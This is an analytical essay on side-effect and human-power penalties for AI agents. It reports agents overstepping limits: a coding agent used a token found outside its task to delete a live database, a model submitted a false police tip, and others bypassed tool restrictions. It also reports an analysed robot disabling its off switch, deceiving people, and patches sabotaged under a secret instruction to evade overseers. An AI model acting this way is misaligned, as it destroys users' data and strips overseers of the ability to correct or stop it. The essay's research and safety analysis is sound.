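$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h(s)},$$

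where *W*<sub>h</sub> is person *h*'s power and ξ > 0 sets the aversion to inequality. Two people with 1 bit each have a total of 0 at ξ = 1. If one has 2 bits and the other has none, the total is −0.32.

At ξ = 1, when two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one can make up for the other losing their last bit. Heitzig and Potham connect this to minimal individual rights. The protection weakens as the group grows. With three people, the agent can take away one person's last choice if it raises each of the other two from two sure options to five. In general, the guarantee holds against gains to at most 2<sup>ξ</sup> − 1 other people, so protecting one person against gains to a million requires a ξ of about 20.

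The robot must also weigh the present against the future and safe plans against risky ones. It uses

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\right],$$

where γ<sub>r</sub> is the robot's discount factor, a positive η discourages swings in power over time and a positive ρ discourages uncertainty. For these two steps the axioms also permit formulas that are neutral or that favour swings and risk. Heitzig and Potham pick the cautious versions because of the incentives they want the robot to have.

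Finally, the robot picks each action with probability proportional to 2<sup>βQ</sup>, where *Q* is the long-term power, in bits, that it expects after the action. It is therefore more likely to choose actions with a higher *Q*, but doesn't always choose the best one. A higher β makes it do so more reliably. Heitzig and Potham expect their formula to miss some aspects of power, and a robot that maximised it fully might drive those aspects to extremes.

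### The full disk in bits

Compressing the archive leaves the user able to write A or B, which is 1 bit. Deleting it or taking over the account leaves only B, which is 0 bits.

| Action | Task reward | User's power | Total at weight 0.1 | Total at weight 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the archive | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Compress the archive | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Take over the account | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
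| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If we add this score to the task reward, the agent compresses once the weight on the score exceeds 0.2. The threshold was 0.6 when we scored the user's menu by average attainable value, but only because that measure counted the same loss as 1/3 instead of 1. The score also penalizes deleting the user's account, which attainable utility preservation does not.

Suppose the machine has a second user, and the agent can earn the full task reward by deleting the second user's archive. If the agent counts only the first user's power, it deletes the archive at every weight. If it uses *P* with ξ = 1, deleting the archive lowers the total from 0 to −0.58, and the agent compresses instead of deleting once the weight exceeds about 0.34.

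The score doesn't rule out every takeover. Suppose the agent takes the account but reliably writes whichever report the user asks for. She can still get A or B, so her power is 1 bit, and the takeover scores higher than compressing at every weight. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent assume that it may break down or become corrupted. If the user expects to get A from the agent only 90% of the time, her power at ζ = 2 falls to log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 0.81) = 0.86 bits, and the agent compresses if the weight is above about 1.4.

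Heitzig and Potham's own robot has no task reward, so it is indifferent between compressing and doing nothing. If it considers only the user's power right after it acts, with ξ, η and ρ at 1 and β at 5, it picks each of these with probability 32/66. It still deletes the archive or locks the user out 3% of the time. A higher β makes this rarer but weakens the protection that soft maximisation was meant to give.

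They also mention using power as a constraint, so that a robot helps its user only in ways that don't reduce people's long-term power. In this example, the constraint rules out deleting and taking over. Compressing has the highest task reward of the remaining actions, so the robot chooses it without needing a weight on power. They warn that in other situations there may be no action that satisfies the constraint.

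### What such a robot would do

In a small test in the 2025 paper, a person stands behind a locked door, and the robot counts every open square as a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce help without information about the person's goal. But the test had only one person and no off switch, so it couldn't reveal the problems that worry its designers. Most of their other predictions come from simple models or informal argument. They have announced a companion paper on computing the measure at scale and testing it.

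A person's power, on this measure, can fall when she has too many options, which answers the objection that too many options overwhelm people. Suppose she is more likely to pick the wrong item from a longer list, and gets what she wants 88% of the time from two options, 60% from six and 13% from fifty. At ζ = 2 her power is 0.63, 1.09 and −0.22 bits, so the robot would prefer to offer her six options, then two, then fifty. A robot maximizing empowerment would prefer the longest list. The result depends on how well the robot estimates her error rate, and a robot that overestimates it would narrow her choices for no good reason.

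The robot also asks people to confirm their commands. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and γ<sub>h</sub> is 0.99, asking once raises her capability from 0.89 to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it because the added delay outweighs the benefit of fewer errors. The robot makes binding promises about how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better if they know what it will do. It also tends to follow social norms, because people who expect others to follow those norms would otherwise fail to coordinate.

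How the agent treats its off switches is less reassuring. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. Each working button gives the person an extra bit, because she can choose whether to press it. But she loses the robot's help temporarily if she presses pause, and permanently if she presses destroy. In most cases the robot disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working only if it doesn't expect her to use it much.

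In their numerical example, the robot's help is worth 10 bits and it keeps the pause button if the chance of a press at each step is below about 1 in 11. That calculation scores a step at which she has *W* bits as −1/*W*, but with ξ and η at 1 their objective scores it as −2<sup>−W</sup>. The objective's own formula gives a much stricter condition. If the help is worth *d* bits and the chance of a press is *p*, the robot keeps the button only if

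$$\gamma_r\, p\, (2^d - 1) < 1.$$

This holds for help worth 1 bit if *p* is at most 1, for 3 bits if *p* is below about 1 in 7, and for 10 bits if *p* is below about 1 in 1,000. So the more valuable the robot believes its help is, the less willing it is to let anyone interrupt it. People would most want to pause a robot that had this estimate wrong, but a robot that overrated its help would be more likely to have disabled the button already.

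Heitzig and Potham list other behaviour that people may not want. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if that helps them attain their goals. For instance, if two neighbours will each save water only if the other does, the robot could tell each that the other has already started. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for the gap between what people believe about each other and what its model predicts. The robot might also shift power between people or between periods, or gain more power for itself than it gives to anyone, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

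They say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, since each occurs only when it raises total human power by their measure. But they chose soft maximisation because they expect that measure to leave things out. A robot that deceives people to raise their measured power may be exploiting one of those omissions, and we can't use the same measure to check whether it is.

### Options people misuse or don't want

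The neutrality condition gives a person's ability to poison her neighbour the same direct weight as her ability to cook him dinner, so any difference in their value has to come from the consequences. If she uses the poison, the neighbour loses all his later options, and the aversion to inequality makes his loss count heavily. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect the robot to provide dangerous means only if it predicts that people will most probably not use them to do harm, and to be more cautious about harm to others than about self-harm.

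But the robot needs to predict what people will do with those means, and it has no beliefs about their actual goals. It averages over a list of possible goals, so its prediction depends on how many of them involve poisoning someone. If the list included every conceivable goal, the robot could judge ordinary people to be dangerous. It could also judge a poisoner to be safe if the list left out malicious goals.

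Some people want a particular outcome and don't care about having a choice. The leader in the dead-end experiment wanted the apple, and the user with the full disk wants free space. Heitzig and Potham's formula handles these cases better than a count of reachable states does, because it rewards the chance of actually attaining a goal. A robot that kept every option open by never obeying a command would score badly. But the robot still gives no extra weight to the goal the person asked for.

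They suggest a middle course in which the robot learns what people want and gives more weight to the goals they are likely to have. This makes the robot more useful but protects people less. Suppose it becomes 95% confident that the user will want report B. Deleting the archive then reduces her power by log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.95) = 0.07 bits instead of 1, and so does locking her out of her machine. An agent that also earns the task reward would compress the archive only if the weight on her power were above about 2.7.

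## Irreversible actions by language-model agents

Heitzig and Potham designed their robot to give people options without knowing what those people want. Language models, by contrast, learn from text what people usually want and what counts as damage, so nobody has to tell a coding agent that a company's customer records matter. Agents built on these models have destroyed such records anyway, and it isn't obvious that measuring people's options would have caught what went wrong.

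### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. Crane, the founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, was working in staging, a test environment. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. This required a token, a string that works as a password for programs, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's account at Railway, its cloud provider. The agent then sent a single request, which took nine seconds to delete the volume and the live data on it.

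When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether other environments shared the volume. It also quoted its instructions, which forbade irreversible commands in git, a version-control program, unless the user asked for them. A model's later explanation is weak evidence about what caused its action, but this one does show that the model could recognise the damage once Crane asked.

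Crane restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them, so Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the missing data. It later did, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026), which reproduces Crane's announcement of 27 April.

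Railway's account differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that the backups disappeared because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer asks for them. Crane also wrote that Railway offers no way to limit a token's powers. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one project or one environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the token involved could do far more than its purpose required.

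So neither the agent nor Crane could undo the deletion, but Railway could. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, a full record of the earlier state existed, and only Railway had the authority to restore it. Their remaining condition, that outsiders haven't yet acted on the change, no longer held by Saturday morning.

### Scoring the token and the deletion

Taking the token closed off no options, so relative reachability gives it no penalty. Attainable utility preservation would barely penalize it either, although it seems better suited to this case because it counts gains as well as losses. It compares reading the file now with doing nothing for one step, and an agent that waits a step can still read the file afterwards. The off-switch example had the same problem, and simulating a longer wait solved it because the agent eventually lost its chance to disable the switch. A longer wait would not help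 with the token, which would still have been in its file.

Attainable value assumes the best possible policy, and the best policy for many goals would have found the token. By this measure, the agent gained access when Crane saved the file on a disk the agent could read. A designer could instead calculate attainable value for an agent that uses only the credentials its user gave it, so that the token would count as a very large gain. But she would first need a list of the permitted credentials, and with that list she could block all the others.

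Every measure of options counts the loss of the live database if whoever computes it knows the volume is live. The agent thought it was deleting test data, if its explanation is accurate. Suppose fixing the mismatch is worth 1, and the penalty is 0.1 for losing test data and 100 for losing live data. An agent that can only delete the volume or do nothing will delete it if it thinks the chance that the data is live is below 0.9%.

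The calculation from the forest example does better. If there is a 0.5% chance that the volume holds something other than test data, deleting it immediately is worth 0.40, while checking first and deleting it only if it holds test data is worth 0.90. Checking therefore adds about 0.5, half the value of the whole task, and would have taken a few seconds. An agent that plans ahead with the same penalty would check, but an agent that is certain the volume holds test data has no reason to. No penalty on lost options can correct a mistake in the beliefs used to calculate it.

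### A tip that nobody can unsend

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a different mistake. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model submitted a message saying it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

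Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions from Anthropic's report. They prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. The rule at PocketOS had a similar gap. It mentioned git, but the agent deleted the volume through Railway's own interface. In both cases, as with the vase, the designer's list left out what happened.

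Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

The agent can't unsend the tip, but almost all of its other options remain open. Relative reachability could give the tip nearly any score, depending on how the designer describes the world. If the description includes one yes-or-no entry for whether the site has received a message from the agent, the agent can never change that entry back to "no". It can then no longer reach half of all states, so the penalty is 1/2, the same as for the first broken vase. Without the entry, the penalty is 0. Under either description, a polite question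 about opening hours sent through the same form would get the same score as the tip.

Attainable utility preservation also gives roughly 0 unless an auxiliary goal happens to involve the message, because the agent can still do whatever it could do before. A human power metric at least registers a loss, since a false lead can waste a detective's time. Suppose she has a 20% chance of solving the case, and there is a 10% chance that someone follows up the false lead, which would reduce her chance to 19%. If all her goals together contribute 2 to the sum in Heitzig and Potham's formula, the tip reduces her power by about 0.0003 bits, compared with the 1 bit that the user with the full disk lost when she lost her archive.

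People objected to the tip because it was false and concerned a real death. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks telling the truth above limiting impact, and the truth-telling objective would flag the tip without reference to options.

| Step | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation | Human power metric | Label on the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the token | No | Barely | Only if it predicts misuse | No, it is a read |
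| Delete the volume | If the agent knows the data are live | If the agent knows the data are live | If the agent knows the data are live | Yes |
| Submit the false tip | Depends on the list of states | Hardly | Hardly | Yes |

The last column uses Kovalenko and Redchych's labels, which class a call as irreversible if it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money.

Anthropic's other examples look more like the token than like the tip. Its report groups the behaviour into four categories. In the three that don't involve forms, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. All of these extend what the agent can reach without necessarily taking anything from anyone, so a penalty for losses alone would miss them. Anthropic attributes most of the cases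 to persistence, meaning that the model works around an obstacle when it should stop. That describes the credential mismatch well but fits the tip poorly, since nothing stood in the model's way.

We cannot tell from any of this how common such actions are. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it had reviewed.

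### A penalty that adjusts its own weight

Attainable utility preservation leaves the designer to pick λ, and it needs values for the auxiliary goals that nobody knows how to compute for an agent at large on a computer. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* tackles both problems. It keeps the form of the penalty but lets any score take the place of attainable value:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|,$$

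where *a*<sub>0</sub> is a cautious default action, such as deferring to a person, and each *q*<sub>i</sub> is a score from an overseer, which can be a smaller language model. The agent takes the action with the highest *U* − λΔ, where *U* is how good it considers the action for its task.

After each action, someone or something reports a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, where 0 means that nothing bad happened. The designer chooses a tolerable average loss α and a step size η, and the weight changes by

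$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a full violation raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015, so one full violation offsets the decrease from 19 safe actions.

The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. Suppose that above some level λ̄ the penalty always outweighs the task, so that the agent takes the default action, which by assumption does no harm. Then λ falls whenever it is above λ̄, and it can never exceed λ̄ + η. But λ is just its starting value plus η times the total loss in excess of α per action. A limit on λ is therefore a limit on the excess, and after *T* actions the average loss is at most

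$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}.$$

If the target is 5%, λ̄ is 3 and λ starts at 0, the guaranteed rate is 8.7% after 300 actions and approaches 5% as the number of actions grows. The proof makes no assumption about which situations come up, so it holds even if an adversary picks them.

In one test, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. Half the time, the agent followed a secret instruction to insert a security hole in its most thorough patch. The default was a minimal patch, which never contained a security hole. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch, and each copy saw only four random files from the project.

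| Target rate | Patches with a security hole | Issues solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The calibration clearly works, but making the agent safer greatly reduced its performance. At the 5% target, the agent kept only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that separate the unrestricted agent from the minimal patch. In a text adventure game with ethical choices, the penalty reduced performance less. Violations fell from 21.5% of steps to 10.9% at a 10% target, and average reward fell from 54 to 49.

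The overseers in these two tests rated how suspicious a patch looked or how ethical a move was, so the penalty no longer measured the agent's options. The absolute value was originally meant to penalise gains in power, but when applied to ratings of suspicion, it penalises a patch that looks much safer than the default as heavily as one that looks much more dangerous.

A target for the average rate is also the wrong kind of guarantee for PocketOS, because an agent that destroyed a live database once in a thousand actions would easily meet a 5% target. Its safe actions between disasters would lower λ, which in the coding test can fall as low as 0, where the penalty has no effect. The paper acknowledges that the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommends monitoring individual actions as well.

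Late reports also weaken the guarantee. If losses are reported up to *D* actions late, the bound rises by *D* / *T*. Anthropic found the police tip after 72 days. For an agent that takes 100 actions a day, a delay that long would still add ten percentage points to the bound after nearly two years.

### Labels and confirmation

A label still applies when the agent is wrong about its situation. Deleting a volume is a deletion whether it holds test or live data, so a rule requiring the agent to ask before any deletion would have applied at PocketOS despite the agent's guess.

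Kovalenko and Redchych built a simulated office with 18 tools for calendars, email, contacts and tasks. Each tool has one of four labels, depending on whether it only computes, reads data, makes a change that can be corrected later, or makes a change that can't be undone. Before making a change that can't be undone, the agent must propose it and wait for approval. A program replays each run and uses the labels to check whether the agent followed this rule, so no person or model has to judge the transcript. On one set of test tasks, the untrained base model deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times.

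Training on good examples raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 74% to 83% in an online shop with tools that were new to it. Caution carried over less well. The model had learned to request confirmation before using tools with particular names, and it did so much less often with unfamiliar tools. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. Enforcing the rule outside the model looks safer than relying on a small model to generalise it.

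Labels can also cover harms that don't reduce options. Kovalenko and Redchych cite tests in which frontier agents repeated an action in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. A customer who receives the same email twice has lost no options, but a second label, for actions that shouldn't be repeated, covers this mistake.

The PocketOS case exposes a weakness in labeling tools, though. The agent deleted the volume with a general command that can send any request to any web address, so a label on that command would have to cover both harmless requests and disastrous ones. Only Railway's own system could distinguish between them. Crane therefore asks for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner.

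Confirmation is also only as good as the question. If the agent had asked to delete a *staging* volume, Crane might well have agreed.

### What models will pay to avoid harm

An agent that can identify damage may still give too little weight to avoiding it. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) tests how language models weigh damage against fuel. The models drive two tractors that bring in corn across a pasture with animals, hay bales and rocks. When something is in the way, the tractor stops and the model chooses whether to drive over it, swerve, or take a long way round. Driving over an animal or a bale carries no penalty. Swerving usually takes 2 units of fuel, about 1% of a tank in one of the games, and sometimes takes none. Hitting a rock takes 10 units and dents the tractor. Every tractor has enough fuel to finish the harvest without hitting anything.

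Nine models made 7,201 decisions. All of them avoided nearly every rock, so they understood the controls and the prices. When the briefing said that the drivers' morality would count towards their score, the share of animals killed ranged from 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 98.8% for GPT-4o mini, and did not track ability. GPT-5.6 Terra also brought in the most corn, so sparing animals did not reduce its harvest much.

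The briefing affected the models' choices more than the price did. Of the six models that reason before answering, five killed fewer than 6% of animals under the moral briefing, but all six killed more than 84% when the briefing didn't mention morality. Adding four lines about how the tractor works to the moral briefing raised the share of animals killed from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while an irrelevant passage of the same length made no difference.

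We can read these choices as a weight on side effects, like the λ that designers have to pick. If a model will give up 2 units to spare a pig but won't give up 4, its weight on the pig is between 2 and 4 units. But a few sentences about driving can change the weight severalfold.

This is the best argument in these studies for a general penalty, because a fixed formula gives the same result whatever information about tractors the briefing contains. But the formula would be much cruder than the models at their best. If nothing else has changed, flattening a bale and killing a pig each put half of all states out of reach, so relative reachability penalises them equally. It also penalises picking the corn. By contrast, under the moral briefing, six of the nine models spared animals at least 61 percentage points more often than bales. A designer could give animals more weight in the formula, but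 it would be simpler to start by writing "don't run over animals" in the briefing.

### Repairing the damage

The stepwise baseline gives an agent no reason to restore a deleted database, just as it gives no reason to close the door that lets the wind in. Attainable utility preservation penalizes the agent for deleting the data and again for restoring them, because restoring them counts as a gain and the method penalizes gains as well as losses.

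*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats repair as a separate task, defined as getting from a harmful state to a safe one in the way people would prefer. For instance, an agent could disconnect a computer infected by a bad update from the network, roll it back to a backup or wipe it completely. In 1,130 pairwise comparisons of recovery plans, people preferred fast, narrowly targeted repairs, even if these were somewhat less thorough. By contrast, a measure of options would tend to rank highest whichever plan restored the most.

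They then trained a model on these judgements to choose among an agent's candidate plans, and tested it on 50 tasks, such as recovering files or stopping malicious programs. It scored 120 Elo points above the plain agent and 45 above one that followed written criteria. On the usual Elo scale, that means people would prefer its repair to the plain agent's about 67% of the time, and to the other agent's about 56% of the time.

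The preferences themselves varied between raters. When two people rated the same pair of plans, their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If both answers were equally common, that means they gave the same answer about 57% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that a good repair depends on whose interests come first, and suggest that future systems adapt to the individual user. Their method also assumes that the harm has already been detected by other means, which took more than two months in the case of the police tip.

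At PocketOS, the agent could not repair the damage because Railway held the only recent copy of the data. Abdelwahab adds that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make things worse, whereas a person would stop and ask for help. After a deletion like this one, the best recovery policy may be to stop at once and tell somebody.

### What a measure of options would have to add

The first proposals for penalising side effects needed a general measure to substitute for common sense. Language models already have much of that common sense, and newer models apply it more reliably. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports rates of destructive behaviour of 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, and 18–25% for Claude Mythos Preview. Testers wrote the beginning of the model's output in these runs, so the rates are weak evidence about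 ordinary use. The summary does not attribute the improvement to a measure of options.

Backups make such a measure less necessary. After the incident, Railway changed its interface so that every deletion takes 48 hours to become final, as was already the case on its website. Like the planner's decision to preserve the forest, the delay keeps both choices open, and it costs two days' storage. In the meantime, the user is likely to find out whether she needed the data. If she can easily undo a deletion, a correct measure of her options gives it almost no penalty, and the agent hardly needs one.

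It can be hard to know what a backup covers. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer, who had erased the contents of a live database with a command inside the database, asked for the kind of rescue that PocketOS got. Someone replied that the two cases were very different, because Railway's safeguards are for the deletion of whole volumes. Deleting a whole volume, though more drastic, may therefore have been easier to reverse than erasing the database's contents. A label that marks both commands as deleting data can't show this difference, and someone relying on common sense might assume the opposite. A measure of what each person could still restore would rank the two actions correctly if someone supplied the facts about the backups.

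A measure of flexibility could be tested on pairs of tasks that differ only in what someone could restore afterwards, such as the same deletion with and without a second copy elsewhere. A useful measure should stop the agent when the loss would be permanent and let it proceed when it wouldn't. It should be compared with the same model instructed to check for backups first, and with the same model required to confirm every deletion. People tire of approving actions, so each method should be allowed the same number of interruptions, say 20 per thousand actions. The measure is worth adding if, within that limit, it prevents more harm than the model's own judgement does, without leaving more tasks undone. None of the 2026 studies described here makes this comparison for a language-model agent.

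The test would also have to hide its purpose. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. A warning about lost options also gives the agent a strong hint about what the experimenter is looking for, so the comparison group needs an equally strong hint. Since models behave better in real use than in tests, a penalty that prevents many accidents in tests could prevent far fewer in real use, where there are fewer to prevent.

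## Which axioms each proposal satisfies

An experiment on paired tasks would show whether a measure of options prevents harm, but we can determine on paper whether it expresses a preference for flexibility in Kreps's sense. To do so, we leave out the task reward, hold everyone else's behaviour fixed, and treat each proposal as a ranking of menus. A proposal satisfies both monotonicity and ordinal submodularity if its score is a sum over taste states of the best value on the menu, or an increasing function of such a sum. A single counterexample is enough to show that a proposal violates either axiom.

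### Penalties for lost options

Relative reachability subtracts losses, whereas Kreps's formula adds up values. But a loss below a baseline is just the baseline minus a capped value. Let *x* be the set of policies the agent can still follow, *R*<sub>m</sub>(*z*) how well policy *m* reaches state *z*, and *b*<sub>z</sub> how reachable *z* is from the baseline. Then

$$-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z} \max\Big(b_z - \max_{m \in x} R_m(z),\, 0\Big) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z} \max_{m \in x} \min\big(R_m(z),\, b_z\big) - \text{constant}.$$

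The sum on the right has Kreps's form, so relative reachability satisfies both axioms if the baseline is fixed. Each state *z* corresponds to one taste state, in which the agent wants to reach *z* but gains nothing from reaching it more easily than the baseline allows. On the full disk, with inaction as the baseline, the caps are 1 for A and B and 0 for C. The menu {B} scores 1/3, while {A, B} and {A, B, C} both score 2/3.

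However, the caps can violate the independence axiom for lotteries. Suppose the baseline gives a state a reachability of 0.5. A menu that reaches it with probability 0.5 then beats one that reaches it with probability 0.25. If we mix each menu in equal parts with one that reaches the state for certain, the probabilities rise to 0.75 and 0.625. Both are above the cap, so the menus tie.

The future-task reward has the same form, with one taste state for each possible next task. The tastes are uncapped if the reward has no baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* shows that when a baseline is added in a deterministic world, each task contributes the smaller of the agent's value and the reference agent's value, which is again a capped taste.

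When outcomes are random, adding an option can lower the score, which violates monotonicity. Suppose the reference agent needs ten steps to finish a task, and so does the real agent by its only route. At γ = 0.9, the task contributes 0.35 to the score. Now add a gamble that finishes the task in one step half the time and otherwise never finishes it. The simulated agent takes the gamble because, considering the task alone, it is worth 0.45 rather than 0.35. But the reward arrives only when the slower of the two agents finishes, so the task now contributes 0.17. The designer could fix this by letting the simulated agent choose whichever policy earns the most filtered reward.

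We have already written POWER in Kreps's form, so it satisfies both axioms. It also satisfies independence, because a lottery's value under each reward function is its average reward.

### A baseline that moves at each step

The proof for relative reachability requires caps that don't depend on what the agent does. Both the starting-state baseline and the baseline of inaction from the start provide such caps. Under inaction from the start, the caps may change over time, but they change in the same way whatever the agent has done. The proof doesn't cover the stepwise baseline, because its caps depend on the agent's earlier actions.

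Before the agent deletes the archive, the cap on A is 1, so {A, B} ranks above {B}. Afterwards, doing nothing leaves only {B}, so the cap on A is 0 and the two menus tie. Suppose a colleague then unexpectedly offers an old copy of the archive that expires tonight, and restoring it costs 0.1 of task reward. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the agent restores the copy when β is above 0.3. With the stepwise baseline, it never restores the copy because the menus tie and restoring loses reward. It leaves the front door open and lets the wind break the vase for the same reason.

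The stepwise ranking still satisfies both axioms at any single step. Over a whole episode, though, the sum of the penalties doesn't define a ranking of menus. An agent that deletes the archive and then restores it ends with the same menu as an agent that never touched it, but loses β/3 of reward.

### Penalties for gains

Attainable utility preservation violates monotonicity on the full disk, where {A, B} has no penalty and {A, B, C} has a penalty of λ/3. It also violates ordinal submodularity. The menus {B} and {A, B, C} each differ from the baseline {A, B} by one option, so adding A and C to {B} makes it neither better nor worse, but adding them to {A, B} makes it worse.

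We can see what kind of preference this is by rewriting the penalty for one auxiliary goal. If *V* is the agent's attainable value for the goal and *b* is its value after doing nothing, then

$$-|V - b| = 2\min(V, b) - V - b.$$

The first term is a capped taste, like those in relative reachability, counted twice. The second is the negative of the agent's ordinary attainable value. The agent prefers flexibility up to the baseline and commitment beyond it. Dekel and colleagues' model allows such a mixture because it can give some taste states negative weight. On the full disk, A and B have positive weight and C has negative weight.

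Krakovna and colleagues treat relative reachability and attainable utility preservation as special cases of one formula. The designer chooses which abilities the agent should keep, such as reaching states or pursuing goals, and separately chooses whether to penalise only losses of ability or all changes in it. Only the second choice affects monotonicity. A version of relative reachability that penalises gains violates monotonicity, and a version of attainable utility preservation that ignores gains satisfies it, provided the baseline is fixed. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising gains can impede desirable changes more than penalising losses does.

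### Measures of a person's options

Heitzig and Potham's human power metric raises the person's capability for each goal to a positive power, adds up the results, and takes the logarithm. If she is fully rational, her capability for a goal is the highest probability of attaining it that her menu offers, discounted for delay. Raising the highest of several numbers to a positive power gives the same result as raising them all and then taking the highest, so the sum has Kreps's form, with one taste state per goal. The logarithm doesn't change the ranking, so both axioms hold.

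Independence fails because the exponent ζ is above 1. Suppose one menu gives her report B for certain, and another gives her a 90% chance of report A and a 10% chance of a third report. She has no choice on either menu. At ζ = 2 the sums are 1 and 0.82, so the first menu ranks higher. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether she gets her menu or report A. The first menu becomes an even chance of A or B, with a sum of 0.5. The second becomes a 95% chance of A and a 5% chance of the third report, with a sum of about 0.91, so it now ranks higher.

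This violation is deliberate, since Heitzig and Potham want the robot to reduce uncertainty. They compare their exponent to rank-dependent utility, a theory of choice that transforms probabilities before using them. Dekel and colleagues' method for recovering taste states from choices no longer applies once the axiom is violated, but the designer loses little here because she lists the possible goals herself.

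Limited rationality has a larger effect. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who chooses among *k* options and is *r* times as likely to pick the one she wants as each of the others. Her power is highest when *k* is about (*r* − 1)/(ζ − 1). When *r* = 7 and ζ = 2, she does best with six options. A seventh makes her worse off, which violates monotonicity. Ordinal submodularity fails too. Adding five particular options to a menu of four leaves the sum at 1.96, but adding the same five to a menu of six lowers it from 2.04 to 1.87. These violations seem reasonable, because Kreps's formula assumes that the person will find the best item on the menu, and she may not.

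Empowerment satisfies monotonicity, since a person can ignore a new action, but it violates ordinal submodularity. Suppose she has only two actions, one that always produces outcome 1 and one that produces outcome 2 or 3 with equal probability. Her empowerment is 1 bit, and it stays at 1 bit if she gains a third action that produces outcome 2 with probability 3/4 and outcome 1 otherwise. But if she also had an action that always produces outcome 3, adding the third action would raise her empowerment from 1.17 to 1.31 bits.

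### The proposals side by side

The last column assumes that the designer adds each score to the task reward with a positive weight.

| Proposal | Whose menu | Source of taste states | Baseline | Gains | Axioms met | Choice on the full disk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative reachability | Agent's | States of the world | Starting state or inaction | Ignored | Both, with a fixed baseline | Takes over at every weight |
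| Future-task reward | Agent's | Possible next tasks | Inaction from the start | Ignored | Both, in a deterministic world | Takes over at every weight |
| Attainable utility preservation | Agent's | Auxiliary goals | Stepwise inaction | Penalised | Neither | Compresses above 0.6 |
| POWER | Agent's | Random reward functions | None | Rewarded | Both | Takes over at every weight |
| Empowerment | User's | None | None | Rewarded | Monotonicity | Compresses above 0.2 |
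| Human power metric | User's | Possible goals | None | Rewarded | Both, if she is fully rational | Compresses above 0.2 |

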